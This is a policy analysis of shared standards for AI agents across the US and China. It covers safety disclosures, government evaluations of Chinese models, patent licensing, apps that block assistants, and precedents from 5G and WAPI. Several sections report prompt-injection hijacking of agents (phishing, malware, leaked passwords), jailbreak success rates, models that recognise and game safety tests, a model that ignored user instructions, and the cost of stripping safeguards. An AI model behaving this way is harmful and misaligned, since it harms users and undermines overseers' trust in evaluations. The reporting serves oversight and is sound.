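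The researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent, using public documents and developers' replies, but ran no tests. Of the 30 agents, 21 came from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. Zhipu's was the only one of the five Chinese agents with a published safety framework, and the only one with a documented compliance standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, and four of them were Chinese.

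Staufer and colleagues warn that the Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. Two native Chinese speakers checked the coverage of safety frameworks, including those published only in Mandarin, so a language error is less likely. But the sample is so small that one more published framework would have raised the share of Chinese companies with one from 20% to 40%.

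Western developers also omit a lot of safety information. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the index, and no information about outside testing for 23. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot's agent and Manus each had information in one. Four agents, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and the German company n8n, had no documented way for a user to stop them. A standard that required disclosure would mean new work for most of the industry, though probably more for the Chinese companies.

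A developer's disclosure can change quickly, as Zhipu's did in 2026. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no results of its own for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the next version, GLM-5.3, it published scores on two hacking benchmarks. It also withheld the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, a restriction that lasts longer than two weeks.

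Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the tests, so its figures warrant some caution. However, CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help build an exploit in ten tests.

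Zhipu was the only Chinese developer in the index with a published framework, yet the safeguards on its next flagship model were easy for a competitor to get around. Counting frameworks is therefore a poor way to compare safety, and the Kazakh bank would learn more from a test of the agent itself.

Models can increasingly recognise safety tests, which makes the results less reliable. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, a certificate from any country will overstate its safety.

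### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In its newest assessment of a Chinese model, published on September 17, 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That assessment is about how much the model could help an attacker. For a shopping agent, it matters more whether an attacker can turn the model against its own user.

A joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI was also limited to hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

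CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 has its latest published results on hijacking. It used two kinds of attack:

1. Public attacks. CAISI collected 31 of them and selected the one that worked best against each model for each of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. It then ran the selected attacks on fresh cases. They never succeeded against GLM-5.2.
2. Tailored attacks. An automated system kept inventing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed American ones.

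The security and safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 with models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from China, and GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus from the United States. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models.

That was a much better result than DeepSeek's in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious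 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the models and attacks had changed. But they suggest that vulnerability to hijacking is a fault of particular models rather than a permanent feature of Chinese ones.

### Is the method fair?

In the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the American models for hijacking with all of their developers' protective software in place, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any. The American models may owe part of their advantage to that software. CAISI acknowledges that the results might differ on Zhipu's own service. It also ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports.

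CAISI's method is a reasonable way to advise the firm in Lyon, which also runs a downloaded model and might add nothing to it. It is less suitable for judging whether Chinese developers take security seriously. A shared standard would need both results, clearly labelled.

The tailored test was also narrow, with one malicious task, one hiding place and five runs for each model. The hijacking benchmark is private, which stops developers from training on it but also stops Zhipu from checking the result. One compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of cases, and have a few testers from different countries keep the rest private.

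CAISI addressed the common complaint that testers pick the benchmarks that suit them by committing to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results of its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its own report.

### Can a rival government be the tester?

Chinese developers have good reason to distrust CAISI and would have trouble accepting a failing result from it. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

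Some Chinese commentators reject US assessments of their country's models altogether. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for the Commerce Department to assess major Chinese models within 72 hours of their release, including for hijacking. The magazine 文化纵横 published a translation, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) ("US report says advanced Chinese AI systems threaten US national security"), with an introduction in which the editors argue that warnings of such threats ultimately serve to lobby for the suppression of China. The deadline would also be hard to meet, since CAISI needed 22 days to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2.

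There are still good reasons to take the results seriously. CAISI published findings that favoured a Chinese model, which it would probably have left out if it were producing propaganda. Other testers have obtained similar results on hacking. CAISI and UK AISI separately judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although UK AISI rated it slightly lower on longer attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Open Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's attack-code ability").

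The private testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. The second result may matter more for agents, because a customer who says "ask me before you pay" needs the agent to comply.

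This agreement would reassure a bank in Kazakhstan more than a developer in Beijing, because Britain and Japan are both American allies. Most of the evidence from other testers concerns hacking ability, so CAISI's hijacking results have not been checked as well as its hacking results. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. If the United States wants Chinese developers to accept its tests as a standard, it will probably have to let testers they trust run the same tests on American models.

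### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, so a Chinese "AI safety" test can cover anything from database leaks to a model's political answers. CAICT, the government think tank behind the November convention on agents, runs the best-known example. Companies register their products, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The 2026 round had five categories, including tests of coding models, development platforms and AI smartphones.

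The round also included agents, but in a category on using AI to improve security. That test seems to measure how well an agent can automate security work, not whether it can resist hidden instructions. A foreign shop might therefore learn very little about hijacking from a CAICT certificate with the word "agent" on it.

Political content, which CAICT's safety benchmark also covers, is the most difficult part to share. American tests cover it too. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) published a "CCP alignment score", which measures how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agrees with. An answer on Taiwan that one tester approved of could easily count against the model with the other. No wording in an international standard will resolve that disagreement, but a standard for shopping agents doesn't need to cover political content.

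Leading American developers concentrate on other dangers. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish documents on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Western companies that sell agents for office work mostly treat safety as compliance and data protection, so Western companies don't share one definition of safety either.

Chinese experts now write about the same catastrophic risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, covers AI systems that escape human control, deceive people or copy themselves, and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Two of the report's three leaders work in Beijing, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, CAICT and MiniMax, one of the start-ups that seem to be absent from AAIF.

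Where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends steps that would look familiar in an American safety framework:

- Test for dangerous capabilities before deployment.
- Set the capability thresholds in advance.
- Keep the means for people to take over, reduce the system's functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

It also calls for evaluations that are comparable and open to review. The World Internet Conference's priorities differ slightly from those of the American developers. It treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing problems now, and considers the conditions for a catastrophe poorly understood. Its recommendations are not binding, and the text states that it doesn't represent the position of any contributor or country. Still, engineers from Huawei and Anthropic could use most of that list as a starting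 point for a standard.

A practical standard could test each danger, such as hijacking, hacking ability and shutdown, separately and report a result for each. China could add its own content rules for products sold in China, and foreign testers would ignore that part of the certificate. A single "safety score" would be a mistake because it would not show whether a model lost points for leaking passwords or for its answers about Taiwan.

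### Who must conform when anyone can change the model?

A certificate for Qwen applies to the files Alibaba released. The Lyon firm can retrain the model, connect it to a calendar and a payment service, and rename the result. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warn that a model can pass through several products this way without anyone disclosing its origin. The committees are openly hostile to Beijing, but an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would pose the same problem.

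CAISI (2026) notes that users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards once they run it themselves, even if those safeguards resist tricky questions well. The House report estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

A standard could place duties on the developer, on the deployer (the firm that runs the agent), or on the finished agent. Each choice leaves something out:

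| Duty falls on | What the standard could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as Alibaba | Tests before release, including with the safeguards removed; published results; warnings about flaws found later | Changes after the download, and the tools and permissions that others add |
| The deployer, such as the Lyon firm | Spending limits, isolation, logs, updates and a way to stop the agent | Flaws inside the model that the firm can't detect, and criminals who run the model themselves |
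| The finished agent | A hijacking test with its actual model, tools and permissions | Later versions, and other products built on the same model |

Staufer and colleagues show why responsibility is hard to divide even when model weights are closed. Companies that build agents with HubSpot's software can't inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agents. The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications. This is a good principle, and it divides responsibility differently for different dangers.

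The finished agent should have to pass the hijacking test, and the deployer should be responsible for the result. The Lyon firm decides whether its agent can read strangers' reviews and spend money in the same session, and it can add protection that Qwen lacks. Alibaba should have to publish its own hijacking results so that the firm knows how much protection to add. The firm should also have to declare which model it started from, so that others can warn it when a tester finds a new flaw in Qwen. A small firm may be unable to afford a new test after every update. A shorter, cheaper test for minor changes would help, but it would be less reliable.

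Duties on deployers do nothing about a model that is good at hacking, because the deployer may be an attacker, who is unlikely to apply for a certificate. The House report cites public reports that someone used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. Any effective duty has to apply to the developer before it releases the weights.

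A shared requirement would hurt Chinese developers most if it said that safeguards must survive determined tampering. It would sound neutral, but open-weight models would have great difficulty meeting it, and the most widely used open-weight models are Chinese. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet it far more easily by keeping their strongest models closed. Chinese experts would therefore have good reason to see it as protection for American companies. But testing without tampering would cover safeguards that an attacker can remove within hours.

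A more promising rule would require outside tests of any model above a capability threshold, after its launch and before the release of its weights. Some Chinese developers already leave time between the two. Zhipu waited two weeks to release the weights of GLM-5.3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27, and the British and American institutes published their joint assessment on July 23. The institutes could run only some of their tests on the hosted model, and no shared standard would have required Moonshot to withhold the weights if the results had been alarming.

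## What do companies gain or lose by joining?

A large Chinese cloud company can probably earn back the cost of joining agent standards work many times over. A small AI laboratory may do better to build agent protocols into its products without joining the groups that write them. Incentives also differ among American companies, because some sell cloud access to Chinese models and others sell competing models.

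### The choice for a Chinese developer

The main attraction is access to tools and customers that already use a shared protocol. By December 2025, MCP had 10,000 active servers, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it (Model Context Protocol, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Moonshot could reach many of these servers and users by supporting MCP too. Some of this work is also useful in China. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that many Chinese developers use MCP and that the map app Gaode and the office suite Feishu support it, although Meituan did not.

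Moonshot can have all of this without joining anything. Members mainly gain early knowledge of changes and a chance to influence them. The fee matters less than the staff time, since the engineers who could write a good proposal on agent payments are often the ones the company needs for its next product. Competitors can also learn from a proposal roughly what that product will do.

The risk of depending on a standard that others control is harder to estimate. The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let its two lead maintainers veto any decision by the other maintainers, and only the lead maintainers can propose changes to those rules. One of the two works for Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. If they rejected an idea from Moonshot, they would be expected to explain why in public, but Moonshot couldn't overrule them. The maintainers also record their decisions and discussions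 on Discord, a chat service that China blocks.

Joining doesn't commit a company to one protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Antitrust Policy* bars participants from making agreements that stop anyone from adopting another standard. Alibaba can therefore use the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) in China and A2A abroad, if it is willing to pay for both.

*Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, cites research that links international standards work with more research spending and more patents, whereas national standards seem to slow innovation. The link is weak evidence that joining makes a company more innovative, because companies with large research budgets can also afford to attend more standards meetings.

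### An illustrative calculation

Suppose two Chinese companies already support AIP at home. Each is deciding whether to support a second protocol abroad and join the consortium behind it. The yearly gain is:

foreign revenue × share that depends on the second protocol × profit margin − yearly cost

All the figures below are invented except the dues, which are the Agentic AI Foundation's list prices for companies new to the Linux Foundation.

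| | Small model laboratory | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers to support the second protocol | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Standards staff and travel | $150,000 | $800,000 |
| AAIF dues | $20,000 (Silver) | $220,000 (Gold) |
| Legal advice, testing and certification | $130,000 | $980,000 |
| **Total yearly cost** | **$900,000** | **$5,000,000** |
| Foreign revenue | $20 million | $1 billion |
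| Revenue that depends on the second protocol (10%) | $2 million | $100 million |
| Profit on that revenue before these costs (40%) | $800,000 | $40 million |
| **Yearly result** | **Loss of $100,000** | **Gain of $35 million** |

The cloud company pays more than five times as much as the laboratory but has 50 times the foreign revenue. It breaks even if 1.25% of that revenue depends on the second protocol, compared with 11.25% for the laboratory. Nobody knows the real share yet, and it will vary a lot between products.

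The laboratory could also support the protocol without joining the consortium, which would save $170,000 in dues and standards staff and turn its loss into a gain of $70,000. If a software bridge halved its engineering bill, it could join and still gain $200,000. Waiving its dues would save only $20,000, so free membership alone would not make joining worthwhile.

Open-weight models make the laboratory's position worse. When the Lyon firm downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may earn nothing from the firm's shoe sales. Alibaba can hope to rent the firm servers later, but Moonshot has less to sell besides its models, so even a very popular model may bring in little foreign revenue to offset the cost of meetings.

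This fits part of the membership pattern, since Alibaba and Huawei have joined AAIF while the start-ups seem to be absent. It doesn't explain the apparent absence of ByteDance and Tencent, which could easily afford the dues and the staff.

### The choice for an American company

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their specifications to AAIF partly to reassure other companies. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* stresses the Linux Foundation's record of vendor neutrality, and OpenAI wants neutral management of shared infrastructure as agents come into everyday use. Reassuring other companies makes commercial sense because if more of them trust MCP, more will build MCP servers, and each new server makes Claude and ChatGPT more useful. Chinese adoption adds services that American agents could use, and a contribution such as OpenSandbox saves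 other members some work.

A shared protocol also makes it easier to replace an American model with a cheaper one. According to Tao, in September 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. If the Oregon shop's sales agent produced 100 million tokens a month, this would cost $396 from DeepSeek and $2,000 from Anthropic. The shop might still prefer Claude because it makes fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't have to rebuild its connections to try DeepSeek.

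Keeping DeepSeek out of the meetings would not prevent this, because anyone can read and implement MCP. Anthropic accepted most of the risk when it published the protocol. Chinese membership adds only a little to that risk, mainly by giving competitors earlier notice of changes and a chance to make their own products fit better.

The political risk depends more directly on who joins. Congressional committees and federal agencies have criticized Chinese models, so an American company that works closely with Huawei may have to defend the relationship in Washington. A company with large government contracts would worry about this more than a start-up that sells shopping software would. So far, the risk hasn't stopped AAIF from admitting Huawei or accepting Alibaba's code.

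### Who can charge for a standard?

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. If nobody can implement a standard without using the invention, the patent is "essential" to that standard, and its owner could in principle demand payment from every implementer. Standards bodies therefore ask owners to promise to license such patents, either royalty-free or for a reasonable fee.

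The formal bodies allow fees. Under the common patent policy of ITU, ISO and IEC, participants should disclose any patents they know of that bear on a draft, including other people's. The patent holder then makes one of three declarations:

- It will license the patent free of charge.
- It will license the patent on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which may include a fee.
- It will do neither, in which case the standard must not depend on the patent.

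The policy leaves the price to negotiation between the companies, and the three bodies don't check whether a patent is valid. According to the ITU guidelines, a patent holder can also insist on reciprocity, which means it only has to license companies that will license their own patents for the same standard. That suits Huawei, which has many patents to trade, but a start-up with none may have to pay for its licenses.

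MCP, at AAIF, is royalty-free. Contributors must normally submit code and specification text under the Apache 2.0 licence. *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license* quotes the central clause, in which each contributor grants users a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free" patent licence. The licence covers patents that the contributor's own work would otherwise infringe, and users lose it if they sue claiming that the software infringes a patent.

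Royalty-free licences suit agent protocols because there are often no unit sales on which to base a royalty. A phone maker can pay a royalty on each phone it sells, but the Lyon firm might start a thousand copies of its agent and delete them a few hours later. Royalties would also be awkward for free software that anyone can copy.

But the Apache licence has gaps. It was written mainly for software, so a lawyer might question whether it protects a company that reads the MCP specification and writes its own program from scratch. It also binds only contributors. If Huawei owned a patent on passing permissions between agents and never contributed to MCP, it would have made no promise under the licence. American companies therefore have a self-interested reason to want Huawei's engineers to contribute, although Huawei would give up possible royalties by doing so.

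### What the Qualcomm deal shows

On October 5, 2026, Huawei and the American chipmaker Qualcomm announced a multi-year agreement to license each other's patents in 5G, computing, AI and networking (Huawei, 2026). Qualcomm also agreed to buy some of Huawei's US patents, subject to regulatory approval, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement* (2026). TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei made its first licence payment to Qualcomm in 2001 and that this is their first 5G patent deal.

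The deal shows that a large American company can still negotiate over AI patents with a company on the Entity List. It is much weaker evidence that the two could build an agent standard together. Patents are public documents, so a company can license an invention without handing over any secret technology. Joint security testing would require the companies to share unpublished material.

The announcement doesn't mention any agent protocol, and the licences don't cover anyone else who uses one. Moonshot would need its own agreement with Qualcomm, and would probably have far fewer patents to offer in return.

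### When an app refuses the agent

A protocol can deliver a request, but the owner of an app decides whether to accept it. ByteDance has run into this problem with both of its Doubao phones.

The first was a prototype sold in December 2025 under ZTE's Nubia brand, with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. The assistant read the screen and simulated the user's taps, so it didn't need the apps' cooperation. Sacks reports that within days many of China's biggest apps had blocked it, including Alibaba's Taobao and the payment app Alipay. WeChat also stopped working properly, though Tencent denied taking targeted action, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

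ByteDance asked permission for the second phone, which went on sale on September 16, 2026. 定焦One (2026), in *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* ("Rejected by half the internet, is there a way out for the Doubao phone?"), explains that the assistant connects through MCP or A2A where an app supports them and otherwise simulates taps. Developers had 30 days to refuse the taps before ByteDance began gradually switching them on. They could also allow some pages or actions and refuse others, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026).

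定焦One counted 155 apps that had refused by mid-October, and Yicai Global counted 151. Four companies (Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan) owned 114 of the 155. Even the DeepSeek and Kimi apps refused, so developers that might want access to other apps for their own agents don't necessarily let other agents in.

The published list doesn't include reasons for the refusals, but some of the security concerns are serious. Sacks reports that banks couldn't tell the first phone's assistant from the customer. One user found a bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao.

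Companies that open their apps to outside assistants could also lose a lot of money. The analyst Ma Jihua told 定焦One that if an assistant sends orders straight to a food-delivery company, the company can no longer recommend dishes or sell advertising space, and does little more than organise couriers. Alibaba's Qwen assistant can order through Taobao's quick-delivery service, but Alibaba's apps refuse ByteDance's Doubao. Alibaba seems to be protecting its business, although it can also check the security of its own assistant much more easily than Doubao's.

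Assistants that ask for less access get more cooperation from app companies, but not full cooperation. The Chinese start-up StepFun makes a phone assistant that uses only the interfaces apps choose to open. Nearly 100 companies agreed to work with it, but Meituan opened its errand service but not its food delivery, and WeChat did not join. WeChat's own assistant similarly needs consent from both the outside service and the user before it can use that service, according to DoNews' *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026) ("Can WeChat's AI avoid the Doubao phone's predicament?"). Meituan was among the first 13 companies to test this arrangement.

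Relations between companies can improve through negotiation. In late 2025, WeChat users reported that Tencent might have blocked Huawei's assistant from starting calls. WeChat now works with the assistant through A2A. A2A gave the two companies a way to connect once they wanted to, but it didn't oblige Tencent to agree.

American platforms block agents too. 定焦One reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant 13 days after its launch. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, the court found that the agent's actions came from the user, but Amazon could still rely on its terms of service to block access. Amazon's cloud business chairs AAIF's board, so even a leading supporter of open agent protocols can still keep agents out of its own store. Shopify, another AAIF member, did connect to Muse.

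A better protocol could help with the security part of these disputes by showing which agent is calling and what its user has approved, but it can't determine who gets the advertising money. Under MCP's antitrust policy, the project won't promote standard commercial terms, so companies have to negotiate commissions themselves. For the small laboratory in the calculation, refusals by big foreign shops could matter more than any consortium fee. If those refusals cut the share of revenue that depends on the second protocol from 10% to 5%, the laboratory's yearly loss would grow from $100,000 to $500,000.

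### Bans and accusations of copying

American laboratories also refuse Chinese customers. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other unsupported regions, even if they operated elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state and that they could use Claude to develop competing models.

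The second worry is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so the alleged distillation would explain DeepSeek's progress much less well than MiniMax's.

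DeepSeek's researchers had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. They said their R1 model hadn't learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models, but that its underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. That reply doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts. Critics say the American companies also trained on other people's work without permission. This criticism has some basis, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, but that doesn't excuse another company for using fake accounts.

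Both the bans and the accusations make standards work harder. If Alibaba's engineers can't use Claude, they can't easily check whether a Qwen-based sales agent works with a shopping agent built on Claude. Logs are even more sensitive, because a detailed log of a disputed shoe purchase could include much of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic would hardly want to give to a company that might train a model on it. Anthropic could reasonably accept a standard that requires logging tool calls and approvals but reject one that requires disclosing everything the model wrote.

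### Chinese models on American clouds

American cloud companies sell Chinese models. Tao reports, citing Zhipu, that Amazon Web Services made Zhipu's GLM-5.3 generally available on its Bedrock service in October 2026. Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 through Azure. Zhipu is on the Entity List, but that restricts exports to Zhipu, not sales of its models.

AWS and Microsoft, which both hold Platinum seats at AAIF, have different interests from Anthropic here. A cloud company can earn money whether its customer chooses Claude or GLM, and a common protocol makes it easier to offer both. Some model developers use Chinese models too. Tao cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta had used Qwen and other models to train a system code-named Avocado. Meta's use of Qwen differs from the fake accounts because Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights for others to use.

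The sales show that distrust of Chinese developers doesn't always extend to their models, but sales like these may do little to bring those developers into standards work. When the Oregon shop runs GLM-5.3 on Bedrock, AWS controls the servers and the customer's access, and can choose how to connect the model to other services. Zhipu gains a route to American customers, but AWS has much more reason than Zhipu to care how the shop's agent proves its identity.

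## Which ways of including Chinese developers have worked or been proposed?

Chinese companies helped write the worldwide standard for 5G phones, but a Chinese security standard for Wi-Fi failed to win approval at ISO and became the subject of a trade dispute. For agents, the most promising approach now is probably a narrow agreement on identity, security tests and incident reports, built on protocols that Chinese developers already use. OpenAI has proposed US-led standards but left China's part in them unclear. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it is a link between governments rather than a technical standard.

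### How rival phone systems became one

In 2000, the ITU approved several incompatible 3G systems, including W-CDMA from Europe and Japan, CDMA2000 mainly from the United States, and TD-SCDMA from China. Each had powerful backers, and approving them all was easier than choosing. A phone built for one system couldn't use another's network without extra hardware.

The systems came together in 3GPP, the mobile standards body. Standards associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States founded it in December 1998 to work on W-CDMA, and China's association joined the next year. 3GPP added TD-SCDMA to its specifications in 2001, so Chinese engineers were already taking part when it began work on 4G. Its 4G standard, LTE, has two modes that share most of their design. One sends and receives on the same frequencies, as TD-SCDMA did, and China Mobile became its main supporter. Qualcomm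 gave up its own 4G system in 2008, and American operators that had used CDMA2000 moved to LTE too.

By the time of 5G, Chinese companies were among the largest contributors to 3GPP. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose a way of correcting errors in radio signals. Huawei favoured polar codes, which a Turkish professor had invented, and Qualcomm favoured LDPC. 3GPP chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for control signals, so every 5G phone uses both.

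3GPP's procedure makes such bargains easier. A company joins through its regional association, its engineers submit proposals, and working groups look for consensus. If they have to vote, a proposal needs 71% support, which companies from one country would struggle to reach alone. The regional associations then publish the finished text as their own standard. China's 5G standard is therefore largely the same document as Europe's, and neither side has to adopt a standard that looks foreign.

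Sharing a standard didn't make governments trust Huawei's equipment. Australia banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and in 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove its 5G equipment, while Huawei's engineers kept working in 3GPP.

### How WAPI failed

China had a real problem to solve when it issued WAPI in 2003, because researchers had broken the security of early Wi-Fi two years before. But China planned to make WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country, and it shared the secret encryption algorithm with only a small group of Chinese companies. A foreign chipmaker would have had to work with one of them and probably reveal details of its own products.

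Intel said it would stop selling some Wi-Fi chips in China because it couldn't comply by the deadline. Three senior US officials protested in a letter in March 2004, and the next month China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

China also took WAPI to the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, where it competed with 802.11i, the IEEE's fix for Wi-Fi security. Some Chinese delegates couldn't get US visas for a meeting in Florida, and China later accused the IEEE of unfair tactics. China published the algorithm in January 2006, about two months before the ballot closed. The national bodies approved 802.11i by a wide margin and rejected WAPI. A Chinese appeal failed, as did a later attempt to revive the project.

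WAPI survived inside China. From 2009, regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and foreign makers including Apple added it.

### Where agents differ from both

Phone companies everywhere needed a shared standard because operators wanted their customers to be able to roam and manufacturers wanted to sell one design worldwide. WAPI, China's wireless security standard, offered foreign buyers very little because they already had Wi-Fi, and a fix for its security flaws was on the way. Demand for shared agent standards is more divided. A shop in Oregon that wants customers from Lyon would benefit from them, but large shopping and messaging platforms can make more money by refusing outside agents.

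Companies also earned patent royalties from their years of work in 3GPP. Huawei could lose an argument over data coding and still collect royalties on other parts of 5G. Under WAPI, foreign companies would have depended on Chinese competitors for access and gained nothing comparable. MCP is royalty-free, which removes a likely cause of disputes but also gives Moonshot less reason to assign engineers to it.

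Compromise was easier at 3GPP than at ISO because 3GPP's members could combine proposals while they were still drafting, whereas WAPI and 802.11i reached ISO as finished, competing standards. Agent protocols fall somewhere in between, since anyone can propose a change to MCP but American companies hold most of the decision-making seats at AAIF.

Neither precedent matches the security risks of agents. A phone network has a limited number of licensed operators, which know whose SIM card is in use. Almost anyone can launch an agent, and it may follow a stranger's instructions while sending correct messages. WAPI was a fixed method that experts could examine once China published it, whereas a developer can change an agent's model overnight.

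The Chinese identity code in GB/Z 185 resembles WAPI more than any other part of today's agent standards does, because a provider in China would control the credentials. It has started better than WAPI did because it is public and still voluntary. Making the code compulsory before foreign agents have a fair way to obtain one would repeat WAPI's worst feature.

### Taking an open protocol to ISO

AAIF could develop MCP or A2A in the open and then submit a stable version to ISO and IEC, as the Linux Foundation did with SPDX. The maintainers and AAIF would have to agree to the submission, and the national bodies would then have to approve it. Chinese engineers could contribute code during development, and SAC, China's national body, could vote on the submitted version.

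In the WAPI ballot, national bodies faced two finished texts with little room to combine them. The same would happen if AAIF submitted A2A while SAC submitted the Agent Interconnection Protocol. A joint drafting group on agent identity, formed before either side considered its text final, would have a better chance of producing a shared standard. It would also help if ISO adopted only the parts of a protocol that rarely change.

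China might find it easier to get an identity standard approved in ITU. *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study the US Congress commissioned from Exovera's CIRA, found that China gains much of its influence there by taking posts and making proposals where it faces no competition. Approval won that way could still help Beijing justify a domestic rule, but it would not show that shops in the United States or France wanted to use the standard.

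### Bridges and double support

One simple way to handle two standards is to support both, as the phones with Wi-Fi and WAPI did. The shop in Hangzhou could likewise support both A2A and the Chinese protocol. This could bring adoption within months, because only the companies that want to trade have to agree. But it would give Chinese and foreign developers no say over each other's protocols.

Phone makers could add WAPI themselves, but the Lyon firm can't issue its own Chinese identity code, and a software bridge doesn't solve that problem. If the bridge's operator handles payment tokens for thousands of shoppers, thieves will also try to break into it, and both shop and customer will have to trust a company they may never have heard of.

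### Recognising each other's tests

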